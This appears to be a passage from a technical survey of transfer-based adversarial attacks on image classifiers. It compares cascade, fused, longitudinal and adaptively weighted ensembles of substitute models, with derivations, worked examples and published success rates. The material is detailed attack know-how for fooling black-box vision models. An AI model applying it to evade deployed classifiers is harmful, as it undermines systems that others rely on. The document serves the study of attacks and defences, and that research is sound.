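The two constructions also require different amounts of computation. With FGSM, the parallel ensemble takes k + 1 gradient calculations and the cascade takes k², which is 4 versus 9 for k = 3 and 6 versus 25 for k = 5. When the two are compared at the same k, the cascade therefore has more chances to adjust the perturbation, as well as a different arrangement of models.

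### Averaging the models before each step

In the stack parallel ensemble, the attacker finishes an attack with each of the first k substitutes before combining anything. In a fused ensemble, the attacker instead combines the substitutes' outputs into one loss, takes one step using its gradient, and repeats. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) proposed the fused approach.

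The attacker can average at three points in the calculation. A classifier first gives each label a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is then minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. Write l_j for the logits of substitute j, p_j for the probability that it gives the correct label and w_j for its weight, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The three options that Dong and colleagues compare are

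$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, p_j$$

$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log \left[\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, l_j\right)\right]_{y}$$

$$J_{\text{loss}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j J_j = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \log p_j$$

At each step of the momentum-based ensemble attack, the attacker runs the picture through every substitute, averages the logits, calculates the gradient of the loss, and updates the picture using momentum. The picture is updated only once per step, but the attacker still has to backpropagate through all k models.

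Dong and colleagues found that averaging logits worked best. They suggest that logits retain fine detail about each model's outputs, which makes the ensemble's weak points easier to find. The mathematics points to another difference. Suppose there are only two labels, and let m_j be the lead of the correct label's logit over the other in substitute j. The gradients are then

$$\nabla J_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{j} w_j \frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{P} \nabla m_j, \qquad \nabla J_{\text{logit}} = -\sum_{j} w_j (1-q) \nabla m_j, \qquad \nabla J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_{j} w_j (1-p_j) \nabla m_j$$

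where P is the average of the probabilities and q is the correct label's probability according to the averaged logits.

Suppose one of two equally weighted substitutes is still 99% sure of the correct label and the other is only 10% sure. When the attacker averages losses, the factor 1 − p_j is 0.01 for the first and 0.90 for the second. If the two are otherwise equally sensitive to changes in the picture, the substitute that is already fooled has 90 times as much influence on the next step. Averaging probabilities reduces the ratio to about 9. Averaging logits gives both substitutes the same factor, which may help explain why it performs better. With more than two labels, the factors also depend on how each substitute divides the remaining probability.

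In a targeted attack, y is the desired wrong label and the attacker lowers the loss. Averaging probabilities can then give a low loss even when one substitute isn't fooled. If three of four substitutes give the desired label a probability close to 1 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is about 0.75 and the loss is only 0.28. Averaging losses would give 1.15, so the attacker would still have a strong incentive to fool the fourth. Liu and colleagues found that some targeted pictures failed on models in their own ensemble, and they point out that their objective doesn't directly require success on any single model.

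Their experiments differed slightly from their formula, which averages probabilities. They calculated a separate update for each of four models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients. They added the four updates, applied the sum to the picture, and repeated the process 100 times. Adding the updates resembles averaging losses, because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the models' gradients. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as an average of losses.

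Fusing and voting can move a colour value in opposite directions. Suppose the gradients of three substitutes at one colour value are +0.9, −0.1 and −0.2. Their average is +0.2, so a fused attack on the average loss raises the value by a full step. In the stack parallel ensemble, each substitute votes with only the sign of its gradient, and the average of +1, −1 and −1 lowers the value by a third of a step. Fusing takes account of gradient size, which is useful if that size carries over to the target but harmful if one model simply has unusually large gradients.

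### Using a different model at each step

Averaging many models at every step takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues wanted to use a large number of ghost networks, the randomly damaged copies of one trained model, and devised the longitudinal ensemble to avoid this cost. At step t, the attacker uses only network M_t:

$$x^{*}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x^{*}_{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} J_{M_t}(x^{*}_{t}, y)\right)\right\}$$

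Ten steps with ten networks take ten gradient calculations, whereas a fused attack on the same networks would take 100.

The FGSM cascade is in effect a longitudinal ensemble that goes through k substitutes in a fixed order and repeats the sequence ρ times. The main difference is that the cascade attacker trains each substitute separately and returns to it in every round, while Li and colleagues generate a new ghost network for each step. Findings about longitudinal ensembles are therefore relevant to the FGSM cascade, but less so to the Carlini–Wagner cascade, where each substitute's turn is a full optimisation.

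The attacker can also average several models at each step and change them between steps. In one experiment, Li and colleagues averaged across ten branches, each of which used a new ghost network at every one of ten steps. The attack used 100 networks but needed only as much computation as a fused attack on ten. With three different trained networks as the branches, the same method uses 30 ghost networks with the computation needed for three.

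Yang and colleagues turn this mixture into an adjustable method, the Selective Ensemble Attack. At each step, the attacker draws m models at random from a pool of s, averages their logits and takes a momentum step. Setting m = s gives an ordinary fused ensemble, and m = 1 gives a longitudinal ensemble with a random order. With m = 4, s = 20 and ten steps, the attack uses about 18 of the 20 models on average. If the attacker never reuses a model across steps, drawing two per step is enough to use all 20. The method is not a version of the selective cascade by Hang and colleagues, despite its name.

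Yang and colleagues argue that earlier attackers had to trade attack strength against time and memory only because they used the same models at every step. The time and memory needed depend on the number of models per step, so the total number across all steps can grow without adding much to either. A cascade can likewise draw on many substitutes while using only one at a time.

### How well the names from machine learning fit

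The stack parallel ensemble has an extra substitute where stacking has a meta-model. Unlike a meta-model, this substitute does not learn which of the other models is reliable.

The first stage of the parallel construction is closer to bagging, because each substitute works independently before the attacker combines the results, though the attacker merges images rather than predictions. A fused ensemble that averages the models' probabilities is a better match for bagging, because the attacker targets the averaged classifier itself.

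Unlike boosting, which adjusts to earlier mistakes, the FGSM cascade follows a fixed procedure. Each round applies one step per substitute, always of the same size and in the same order, whether or not the image already fools that substitute. The attacker also trains all the substitutes before the cascade begins.

In the Carlini–Wagner version, a substitute stops influencing the perturbation once it misclassifies the image by the required margin, but this doesn't increase the weight of the substitutes that still classify the image correctly.

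### Giving more weight to the models that still hold out

A closer counterpart to boosting would shift weight towards the models that the attack has not yet fooled. Perdomo and Singer (2019) do this in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* with the multiplicative weights algorithm, citing work by Freund and Schapire, who also invented AdaBoost. Their method weights classifiers and adds a perturbation in each round, whereas AdaBoost weights training examples and adds a classifier.

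The attacker starts with equal weights and looks for the perturbation v_t that does the most damage to the weighted set. The next step is to reduce the weight of each classifier that v_t fooled:

$$w_i^{(t+1)} \propto w_i^{(t)} (1-\beta)^{M(c_i, v_t)}$$

Here c_i is a classifier, β sets how quickly the weights change, and M is 1 if v_t fools c_i and 0 otherwise. Suppose β = 0.5 and the first perturbation fools two of three classifiers. Their weights halve from 1/3 to 1/6. After rescaling, those two classifiers each have weight 1/4, and the one that was not fooled has weight 1/2.

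After T rounds, the attacker has T perturbations and chooses one at random. Sometimes no single perturbation within the budget can fool every classifier, even though each classifier is vulnerable to at least one. Choosing at random then gives the attacker some chance of fooling each classifier.

Perdomo and Singer prove that the method approaches the best possible mixture if the attacker can find the most damaging perturbation in each round. Finding that perturbation is NP-hard for a large set of linear classifiers, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. In practice, they use gradient descent on a weighted sum of the classifiers' losses. They also assume that the attacker has full access to every classifier the defender might use. A black-box attacker could run the method on substitutes, but the guarantee wouldn't extend to a target outside the set.

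Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, also favour the models that are hardest to fool, but look for a single perturbation δ. Let f_i(δ) be an attack loss that is high when model i still resists. They solve

$$\min_{\delta} \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i f_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \left\lVert w - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{k} \right\rVert_2^2$$

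where the perturbation stays within the budget and the weights again add up to 1. The maximisation moves weight to the most resistant models, while the minimisation adjusts the picture to fool them. The last term penalises weights that are far from equal. Without it, all the weight would go to the single most resistant model, which can make the attack jump from one model to another. With a very large γ, the weights stay equal and the attack becomes ordinary averaging.

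For example, suppose three models have attack losses of 3, 1 and 1. With γ = 10, the best weights are about 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27. With γ = 2, the first model gets all the weight. Wang, Zhang and colleagues alternate between one gradient step on the picture with the weights fixed and one on the weights with the picture fixed, rather than solving for the best weights at every step. This takes hardly more computation than plain averaging, since most of the computation goes into the models' gradients. The weights also show which models are hardest to fool.

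This method corrects an imbalance in averaged losses, where a substitute that still assigns high probability to the correct label has little influence. It may not improve transfer, however. Focusing on the most resistant substitute is worthwhile if it shares its defences with the target, but it might instead be an unusual model that steers the attack in a direction that doesn't work on any other.

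### Two other ways to set the weights

Later attacks also adjust the weights, as the overview in *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) notes, but not always in favour of resistant models. AdaEA, which Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, gives more weight to a substitute whose gradient also works on the others. At each step, the attacker makes a trial picture from each substitute's gradient and tests it on all of them. Let s_{j,i} be the loss of substitute j on the trial picture from substitute i. The score and weight of substitute i are

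$$a_i = \frac{\beta}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{s_{j,i}}{s_{j,j}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}}$$

Each ratio compares the loss that another model's gradient produces on substitute j with the loss that j's own gradient produces. Suppose there are only two substitutes, A and B. A's gradient raises B's loss to 50% of the level that B's own gradient would reach, while B's gradient raises A's loss to only 40% of the level that A's own would reach. With β = 10, the value Chen, Yin and colleagues use, the scores are 5 and 4, so A gets 73% of the weight and B gets 27%. A would get the larger share even if the current picture already fooled it.

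AdaEA also compares the substitutes' gradients at each pixel. Where their directions conflict strongly, with an average cosine similarity of −0.3 or less, it sets the combined gradient to zero and leaves the pixel unchanged for that step. AdaEA gives more weight to the models whose attacks transfer best among the substitutes. This somewhat resembles AdaBoost's final vote, in which more accurate classifiers count for more, but not its reweighting of examples.

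*Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SMER, which combines adjustable weights with a cascade. At each main step, the attacker goes through the substitutes in random order, using each to perturb the picture produced with the previous one. After this inner loop, the attacker discards the resulting picture but keeps the accumulated gradient, then takes one step in that gradient's direction from the picture as it was before the loop. SMER therefore uses the cascade only to find a direction, whereas the cascade by Hang and colleagues starts each round from the picture produced in the previous round.

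During the inner loop, SMER adjusts the weights to increase the loss of the weighted ensemble. Tang and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the loss as the reward, and implement it by gradient descent on the negative logarithm of that loss. The quickest way to raise the loss is to give more weight to substitutes that already favour a wrong label. The weights therefore tend to move in the opposite direction from those in the min-max attack, where the maximisation gives more weight to substitutes that are not yet fooled.

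The weights in SMER probably have less effect than their role in the objective suggests. In the inner loop, the attacker multiplies a substitute's logits by its weight, but then rescales the gradient to a standard size. A larger weight can therefore change how the gradient balances the competing labels, but not increase the substitute's share of the accumulated gradient.

Of these attacks, only the multiplicative weights method and the min-max attack share boosting's central feature of concentrating on what has not yet worked.

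### Computation, memory and running steps at the same time

The weighted methods can require much more computation. As Chen, Yin and colleagues describe it, each step of AdaEA calculates a gradient for each of the k substitutes, tests k² combinations of trial picture and model, and then calculates the gradient of the weighted ensemble. With four substitutes and 20 steps, AdaEA needs 160 gradient calculations through individual models and 320 test runs, while a plain fused attack needs 80 gradient calculations.

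Yang and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using ten steps and a basic attack that smooths the gradient to make it less sensitive to small shifts of the picture. AdaEA took 88.9 minutes, SMER took 92.1, and SVRE, which reduces the variation between the substitutes' gradients, took 37.0. The Common Weakness Attack, from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), took 9.2 minutes. The Selective Ensemble Attack, with four models per step from a pool of 20, took 5.9. Memory use varied less, from 14.3 GB for the Selective Ensemble Attack to 22.0 GB for SMER.

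For plain fusing with four varied networks, using four models per step instead of three raised the time from 3.5 to 4.5 minutes and memory from 16.0 to 17.9 GB. An attacker short of memory can average losses instead of logits, loading the substitutes one at a time and adding up their gradients. This gives the same step as loading them all together but takes longer.

An attacker with k processors can make up for some of the extra computation by calculating all the gradients for a fused step at once. The cascade can't do this for a single image, because each substitute takes the previous one's output as its input, but the attacker can still process many images at the same time.

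The table compares the constructions for one image, with k substitutes, ρ rounds and T steps. The first two rows assume FGSM as the basic attack. Each gradient is one calculation through one model, and the memory column gives the number of models the attacker would normally load at once.

| Construction | Models needed | Gradients calculated | Models in memory | Can models run at the same time? |
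|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative cascade | k | kρ, or k² when ρ = k | 1 | No |
| Stack parallel ensemble | k + 1 | k + 1 | 1 in sequence, k together | The first k can; the last must wait |
| Fused ensemble | k | kT | k | Yes, within each step |
| Longitudinal ensemble | Up to T | T | 1 | No |
| Selective Ensemble Attack | Pool of s | mT | m | Yes, the m models within each step |
| Min-max attack | k | kT | k | Yes, within each step |
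| AdaEA | k | 2kT, plus k²T test runs | k | Yes, within each stage of a step |
| SMER | k | T times the number of inner steps, plus test runs to set the weights | k | Only for the test runs |

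## Why should the order of attack matter?

In a cascade, each step changes the image on which the attacker computes the next gradient, which does not happen in the first stage of the parallel ensemble. This affects the result only if the gradient changes with the image or the perturbation budget limits a step.

### Linear substitutes

Suppose every substitute has two labels and bases its answer on a weighted sum of the colour values. The size of its loss gradient may vary from picture to picture, but the signs stay the same. Write v_j for the signs that belong to substitute j. A cascade that passes once through k substitutes with steps of size s/k then gives the same picture as the average of k separate steps of size s:

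$$x + \frac{s}{k}v_1 + \frac{s}{k}v_2 + \dots + \frac{s}{k}v_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(x + s\,v_j\right)$$

In the merging stage of the stack parallel ensemble, the order of attack makes no difference, because addition gives the same total in any order. This holds as long as no value reaches a limit where the attacker has to clip it, and it does not cover the extra substitute's final step.

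In a small example, a picture has four pixels, the budget is 0.3, and there are three substitutes, A, B and C. The cascade uses steps of 0.1 and the parallel attack uses steps of 0.3.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs for A | + | + | − | + |
| Signs for B | + | − | − | + |
| Signs for C | + | + | + | − |
| Change after one pass, either way | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

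Suppose the target is also linear, and its margin is the correct label's score minus the other label's score. Suppose also that a change to the input lowers this margin by the dot product of the change with (1, 1, −1, 1). One pass then lowers the margin by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 in either construction.

### What happens when the attacker clips

With more rounds, the two constructions produce different results even though every model is still linear. The table shows the change after three rounds, each starting from the picture the previous round produced.

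| Procedure | Change after three rounds | Fall in the target's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade, C last | (0.3, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2) | 1.0 |
| Cascade, B last | (0.3, 0.2, −0.3, 0.3) | 1.1 |
| Cascade, A last | (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3) | 1.2 |
| Parallel, clipping after merging | (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3) | 1.2 |
| Parallel, clipping each picture before merging | (0.3, 0.14, −0.14, 0.14) | 0.73 |

Pixel 3 shows why the cascade in the order A, B, C falls short. In the third round, A lowers the pixel from −0.2 to −0.3. B would lower it to −0.4, but clipping holds it at the limit of −0.3. C then raises it back to −0.2, so the pixel ends the round where it started, even though two of the three models push it down. The parallel attacker adds up the three steps before clipping and reaches −0.3.

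The last substitute therefore determines how well the cascade does in this example, and the order of the other two makes no difference. The cascade loses 0.1 for each pixel on which the last substitute disagrees with the target. A agrees with the target on all four pixels, B on three and C on two. An attacker who cannot see the target doesn't know which substitute to put last.

The timing of the clipping matters even more for the parallel attack. If the attacker clips each substitute's picture before merging, votes to push a pixel value closer to a limit it has nearly reached lose most of their effect, while votes to push it away keep theirs. Further rounds then never lower the margin by more than 0.75.

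Comparing three cascade rounds with a single parallel round would be misleading. The cascade would lower the margin by at least 1.0 and the parallel attack by 0.6, so a target with a margin of 0.8 would resist only the parallel attack. After three rounds of each, with clipping after merging, both attacks would fool the target.

The comparison by Hang and colleagues has a similar imbalance. With three substitutes, the cascade takes nine gradient steps and the parallel construction takes four. Part of the cascade's higher transfer rate may therefore come from the extra steps. This is an inference from the step counts, and the size of the effect depends on the step size and the clipping.

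More steps do not always help. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) made examples on VGG-16 alone and found that I-FGSM transferred less well as the number of steps grew. Better settings alone raised its average success on other models from 36.1% to 51.6%. A cascade of near-identical substitutes behaves much like I-FGSM, so its examples could also transfer less well with extra steps. A fair test therefore has to match the number of steps and the budget.

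### When the loss is curved

Neural networks have curved losses, so a step on one substitute also changes the gradient of the next. The effect is easiest to calculate for two small steps that follow the gradient itself rather than its signs. Write g₁ and g₂ for the two substitutes' gradients at the starting picture. Write H₁ and H₂ for their Hessians, the tables of second derivatives that describe how each gradient changes as the picture changes. After a step of size β on the first substitute, the gradient of the second is approximately

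$$\nabla J_2(x + \beta g_1) \approx g_2 + \beta H_2 g_1$$

The second step follows this new gradient, and the cascade arrives at

$$x_{\text{cascade}} \approx x + \beta(g_1 + g_2) + \beta^2 H_2 g_1$$

The average of two separate steps of size 2β is x + β(g₁ + g₂), so the cascade adds β²H₂g₁ to the parallel result. In the reverse order, it adds β²H₁g₂ instead. An attacker who chooses the order at random adds, on average,

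$$\frac{\beta^2}{2}\left(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2\right) = \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla\left(g_1 \cdot g_2\right)$$

The dot product g₁·g₂ measures how much the two gradients agree. When it is positive, a small step along the first substitute's gradient also raises the second's loss. The extra term therefore moves the image towards places where attacking one substitute helps against the other. The attacker hopes that an image that fools both substitutes will also fool the target.

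A small example illustrates the terms. Let u and v be changes to two colour values, and let the losses be J₁ = u and J₂ = v + uv. With β = 0.1, the parallel attack moves the picture from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1). A cascade that starts with the first substitute reaches (0.1, 0), where the second substitute's gradient has grown from (0, 1) to (0, 1.1), and ends at (0.1, 0.11). The reverse order ends at (0.1, 0.1), because the first substitute's gradient is the same everywhere. The average of the two orders is (0.1, 0.105), which is 0.005 further in v than the parallel attack. The dot product of the gradients is also v, so this extra movement increases their agreement.

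*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) derived this expansion in work on finding starting weights from which a network could learn new tasks quickly. Its successive steps used different batches of training data rather than different models. For k steps, k(k − 1)/2 pairs contribute an extra term, which gives 3 pairs for three substitutes and 10 for five. The number of ordinary gradient terms grows only from 3 to 5, so the effect becomes relatively stronger as the cascade gets longer. The approximation is valid only while β times k remains small.

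Random order is essential to the result. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), which applies the expansion to training on data from several sources, points out that the two indices can be swapped only because they stand for steps, not particular sources. If substitute 1 always goes first, the attacker gets only β²H₂g₁. This term changes the second gradient to fit the initial first gradient, but does not account for how the first gradient changes in the meantime. It can sometimes reduce the agreement between them. An attacker who wants to avoid randomness could go through the substitutes forwards and then backwards.

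The FGSM cascade departs from this calculation because it uses only the signs of the gradients, so a change in the second gradient has no effect unless it flips a sign. If the gradient at one colour value is +0.02, a shift of −0.01 from the first step does not change the second step, but a shift of −0.05 reverses its direction. For very small steps, most signs stay the same and the cascade gives almost the same picture as the parallel average.

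A fused attack, which averages the substitutes' losses before each step, also has some of this effect if it takes more than one step. Two such steps of size β on the average of two losses add

$$\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\nabla\left(\lVert g_1\rVert^2 + \lVert g_2\rVert^2 + 2\,g_1 \cdot g_2\right)$$

to x + β(g₁ + g₂). The agreement term has half the strength that it has in a randomly ordered cascade, and the rest rewards places where each substitute's own loss is steep. The cascade's theoretical advantage is therefore smaller against an iterative fused attack than against a single round of separate steps.

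### The Common Weakness Attack

Chen and colleagues built the Common Weakness Attack around this effect. They treat each model's loss as a curved surface around its nearest peak, the nearby picture that fools the model most. The loss is lower the further the attacker's picture lies from the peak and the more sharply the surface curves. If distance and curvature are uncorrelated, the average shortfall from peak loss across models is at most half the average curvature times the average squared distance. A picture should therefore transfer well if it is close to every model's peak and the surfaces there are fairly flat. They call such a picture a "common weakness".

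They connect distance to gradient agreement through another bound. Write p_i for the peak of substitute i, n for the number of substitutes, and M for a constant that depends on the curvature. At a picture where the average loss is highest,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x - p_i\rVert^2 \le -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j<i} g_i \cdot g_j$$

At such a picture the gradients add up to zero, so the dot products on the right add up to zero or less. They reach zero only if every gradient is zero, which means the picture is at a peak of every substitute. Raising the agreement between the gradients therefore brings the peaks closer to the picture.

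Each round of the attack has four steps, with clipping to the budget after every change to the picture:

1. Take a small step backwards, which makes the picture less adversarial for the substitutes as a group.
2. Go through the substitutes one at a time. For each, calculate the gradient at the current picture, rescale it to length 1, add it to a running total and move the picture by β times that total.
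3. Measure the displacement from the start of the round and add it to a second running total.
4. Return to the picture from the start of the round and take one larger step, using only the signs of the second total.

The backward step favours flat regions of the loss, because the attacker calculates the next gradients at a nearby picture where the attack works less well. Steps 2 to 4 favour agreement between the models' gradients. These steps also form a separate attack, the Cosine Similarity Encourager, named after a measure of how closely two gradients align regardless of their size.

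As in SMER, the attacker keeps only a direction from the inner loop. In the four-pixel example, if all gradient entries have the same size and we leave out the backward step and the inner running total, the displacement after one loop has the signs (+, +, −, +) whatever order the models are attacked in. Three outer steps of 0.1 lower the target's margin by 1.2, without the loss that clipping caused in the cascade.

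The Cosine Similarity Encourager offers a fairer test of sequential steps than the 2018 comparison, because it needs the same number of gradient calculations as a momentum attack on averaged logits (10n for n substitutes and ten rounds). Chen and colleagues' six substitutes were four ordinary ResNets and two models hardened with adversarial examples, a ResNet and a transformer. The sequential attack's success rate against the vision transformer ViT-B/16 was nearly 30 percentage points higher than that of averaging.

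This advantage depended on the choice of substitutes. With only four ordinary ResNets, the sequential attack fooled ViT-B/16 48.8% of the time, compared with 52.9% for averaging. The sequential attack still did better against VGG-16, a convolutional network like the ResNets, by 99.1% to 90.8%. Similarity among the substitutes seems to help mainly when the target shares what they have in common.

Chen and colleagues attribute the first result to averaging, which lets the five ResNets outweigh the one transformer. Rescaling could produce part of the gain even if order had no effect, because it keeps substitutes with large gradients from dominating.

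Compared with the momentum attack, the full Common Weakness Attack raised the average cosine similarity between the substitutes' gradients, a direct measure of their agreement, from 0.185 to 0.193. It also raised the similarity between the gradients of substitutes and targets from 0.024 to 0.032. A value of 1 would mean perfect alignment. Both changes go in the predicted direction but look small beside the gain against ViT-B/16, so the flat loss regions and the rescaling may account for much of the improvement.

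The step size β raises further doubt about the explanation. The expansion is valid only for very small β, but the experiments use β = 50 on gradients of length 1. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a step of that size is a root-mean-square change of about 0.13 per value, about twice the budget of 16/255. Clipping must therefore cut off much of each inner step, and the expansion does not account for clipping. In tests by Chen and colleagues, success rose with β up to a point and then levelled off or fell, which they attribute to growing error in the approximation.

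### Reducing the variance between substitutes

The Common Weakness Attack uses the differences that arise when the attacker visits models one after another. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces SVRE, which also visits models one at a time but tries to remove most of the differences between their gradients. Xiong and colleagues found that gradient signs for the same picture had very low cosine similarity across models. They argue that simply averaging such different gradients can lead the attack to a poor local maximum that works only against the substitutes.

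Each round begins with the average gradient of all the substitutes, g_ens, at the current picture x_t. The attacker then makes a temporary copy of the picture and changes it in an inner loop. At each inner step, they pick one substitute k at random and correct its gradient:

$$\tilde{g}_m = \nabla J_k(\tilde{x}_m) - \left(\nabla J_k(x_t) - g_{\text{ens}}\right)$$

Here x̃_m is the temporary picture after m inner steps. The attacker subtracts the bracket, which is the difference between substitute k's gradient and the average gradient at the start of the round. Suppose that at one colour value the substitute's gradient was 0.9 at the start, the average was 0.2, and the substitute's gradient is now 0.8. The corrected value is 0.8 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.1. The correction removes the substitute's initial excess over the average, leaving the average of 0.2 plus the substitute's change of −0.1 since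 the start of the round.

The attacker adds each corrected gradient to an inner running total and moves the temporary picture by the signs of that total. After the loop, they discard the temporary picture, add the inner total to an outer one and take one step from x_t.

If the losses were linear, their gradients would never change, so the correction would return the average gradient at every inner step and SVRE would give the same direction as a fused attack. With curved losses, a substitute influences an inner step only through the change in its gradient since the round began. For two plain gradient steps, the extra term is on average the same as in the fused attack on averaged losses. Variance reduction therefore removes the cascade's additional reward for agreement, and SVRE's advantage over fusing must have another source. The advantage may come from gathering gradients at a range of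 pictures ahead of the current one before committing to a step.

Xiong and colleagues attacked three networks at a time and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a fourth. Momentum attacks with SVRE succeeded 93.6% of the time on average, compared with 84.1% for plain averaging. But SVRE requires much more computation. With four substitutes and 16 inner steps, one round takes 36 gradients (4 for the average and 2 for each inner step), compared with 4 for plain averaging.

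To check whether extra computation explained SVRE's gain, the researchers gave the averaging attack more rounds, up to 360 gradient calculations, the number SVRE uses in ten rounds. The averaging attack's success rate on black-box models gradually fell. More steps of the same kind evidently do not explain SVRE's result, and we cannot assume that they explain a cascade's. But this check does not separate the effect of the correction from the effect of visiting models at random. Separating them would require an inner loop with the same number of uncorrected steps.

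Chen and colleagues also question the aim of the method, citing evidence that lower variance between gradients does not always lead to better generalisation. The models' gradients can point in nearly the same direction while the target's gradient points in a different one, as happened with the ResNets in the test on ViT-B/16.

### The risk of ending on the same model

A fixed order can favour the last substitute even without clipping. Suppose one colour value ranges from 0 to 1, the first substitute's loss peaks at 0 and the second's at 1, and each step moves the value halfway to the current substitute's peak. After several rounds, the value alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. The attacker always stops after the second substitute, so the final value is 2/3, which is twice as close to the second peak as to the first. A fused attack would settle at 1/2.

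More rounds do not remove this bias, because the value has already settled into a cycle. Smaller steps reduce it, and the final value is about 0.53 if each step covers only a tenth of the distance to the peak. The bias helps the attack if the last substitute is similar to the target and harms it if not, but a black-box attacker usually can't tell how similar they are.

The running total of gradients in the Common Weakness Attack can instead favor the earlier substitutes. Chen and colleagues keep every earlier gradient in this total, so in the first round the first substitute's gradient contributes to every inner step, while the last substitute's contributes to only one. With six substitutes and no clipping, the first would have six times the weight of the last. The attack's derivation averages over possible orders, but the published procedure goes through the substitutes from 1 to n in every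 round.

Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that a sequential attack may overfit to features specific to individual models. They recommend shuffling the substitutes at every iteration, which improved transfer modestly in their tests. The substitute that comes last still influences each picture, but with shuffling it is not the same model every time. Shuffling also provides the random order that the agreement effect requires, without extra gradient calculations.

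## Do more substitutes, and more varied ones, make the attack stronger?

Hang and colleagues found that adversarial examples from both the cascade and the parallel ensemble transferred better when they used more substitutes and when the substitutes differed more from one another. Later studies mostly agree that more substitutes help, but they disagree about diversity, partly because they define it differently.

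### Four measures of diversity

Hang and colleagues varied diversity by building four kinds of ensemble. In one, every substitute was the same model. In the others, the substitutes had different training sets, different architectures, or both. They measured each ensemble's diversity with four statistics from a 2003 paper by Kuncheva and Whitaker on ensembles of classifiers. All four depend only on which pictures each substitute classifies correctly.

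The Q statistic and the correlation coefficient r compare two substitutes at a time. Suppose both are right on a pictures and both are wrong on d. Only the first is right on b pictures, and only the second on c. Then

$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc}, \qquad r = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Both are 0 if the two substitutes make independent mistakes and positive if they tend to fail on the same pictures, so lower values mean more diversity. With three or more substitutes, researchers average the values over all pairs.

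The entropy measure E and the Kohavi–Wolpert variance KW treat the whole ensemble at once. Write n for the number of pictures, k for the number of substitutes and m_i for how many of them classify picture i correctly. Then

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\min(m_i,\ k - m_i)}{k - \lceil k/2 \rceil}, \qquad KW = \frac{1}{nk^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,(k - m_i)$$

Higher values of E mean more diversity. E is 0 if the substitutes are always right or wrong together, and 1 if they split as evenly as possible on every picture.

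For example, suppose three substitutes classify ten pictures as follows.

| Number of pictures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | right | right |
| 1 | right | right | wrong |
| 1 | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

For A and B, a = 6, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 1. This gives Q = (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5 and r = 4/√336, or about 0.22. The three substitutes split on four of the ten pictures, so E = 0.4. Each split adds 1 × 2 = 2 to the sum in KW, which makes KW = 8/90, or about 0.09.

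Q is 1, its highest value, for A and C even though they differ on two pictures, because C is never right where A is wrong. With three substitutes, KW is always two-ninths of E, so both measures rank sets of substitutes in the same order, but with five the two rankings can differ.

### Diversity or better substitutes?

All these measures also depend on accuracy. If C also misclassifies two of the first five pictures, E rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and KW from 0.09 to 0.13, so the ensemble counts as more diverse only because one member has become less accurate. Conversely, E and KW are close to 0 for any three near-perfect classifiers, even if their gradients, which an attack follows, point in quite different directions.

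The comparison of four kinds of ensemble also does not show whether diversity or the quality of the substitutes raised the transfer rate. Changing a substitute's architecture affects how useful it is for the attack as well as which mistakes it makes, as Papernot and colleagues had found with their nine designs. If the model that Hang and colleagues repeated in the identical ensemble was a poor match for the target, most mixtures would have beaten that ensemble. A stricter test would build an identical ensemble from each model in the mixture and check whether the mixture beats the best of them.

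An attacker who trains three substitutes on three synthetic datasets makes about three times as many queries to the target as an attacker who trains one substitute and copies it. Part of the benefit of different training sets could come from the extra information these queries provide. The same problem affects the test of whether more substitutes strengthen the attack, since each new substitute adds queries and, in the cascade, gradient steps.

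Ghost networks give better evidence that diversity itself helps. Each was a worse substitute than the original network, but adversarial examples made with a group of them transferred better. They also required no queries to the target.

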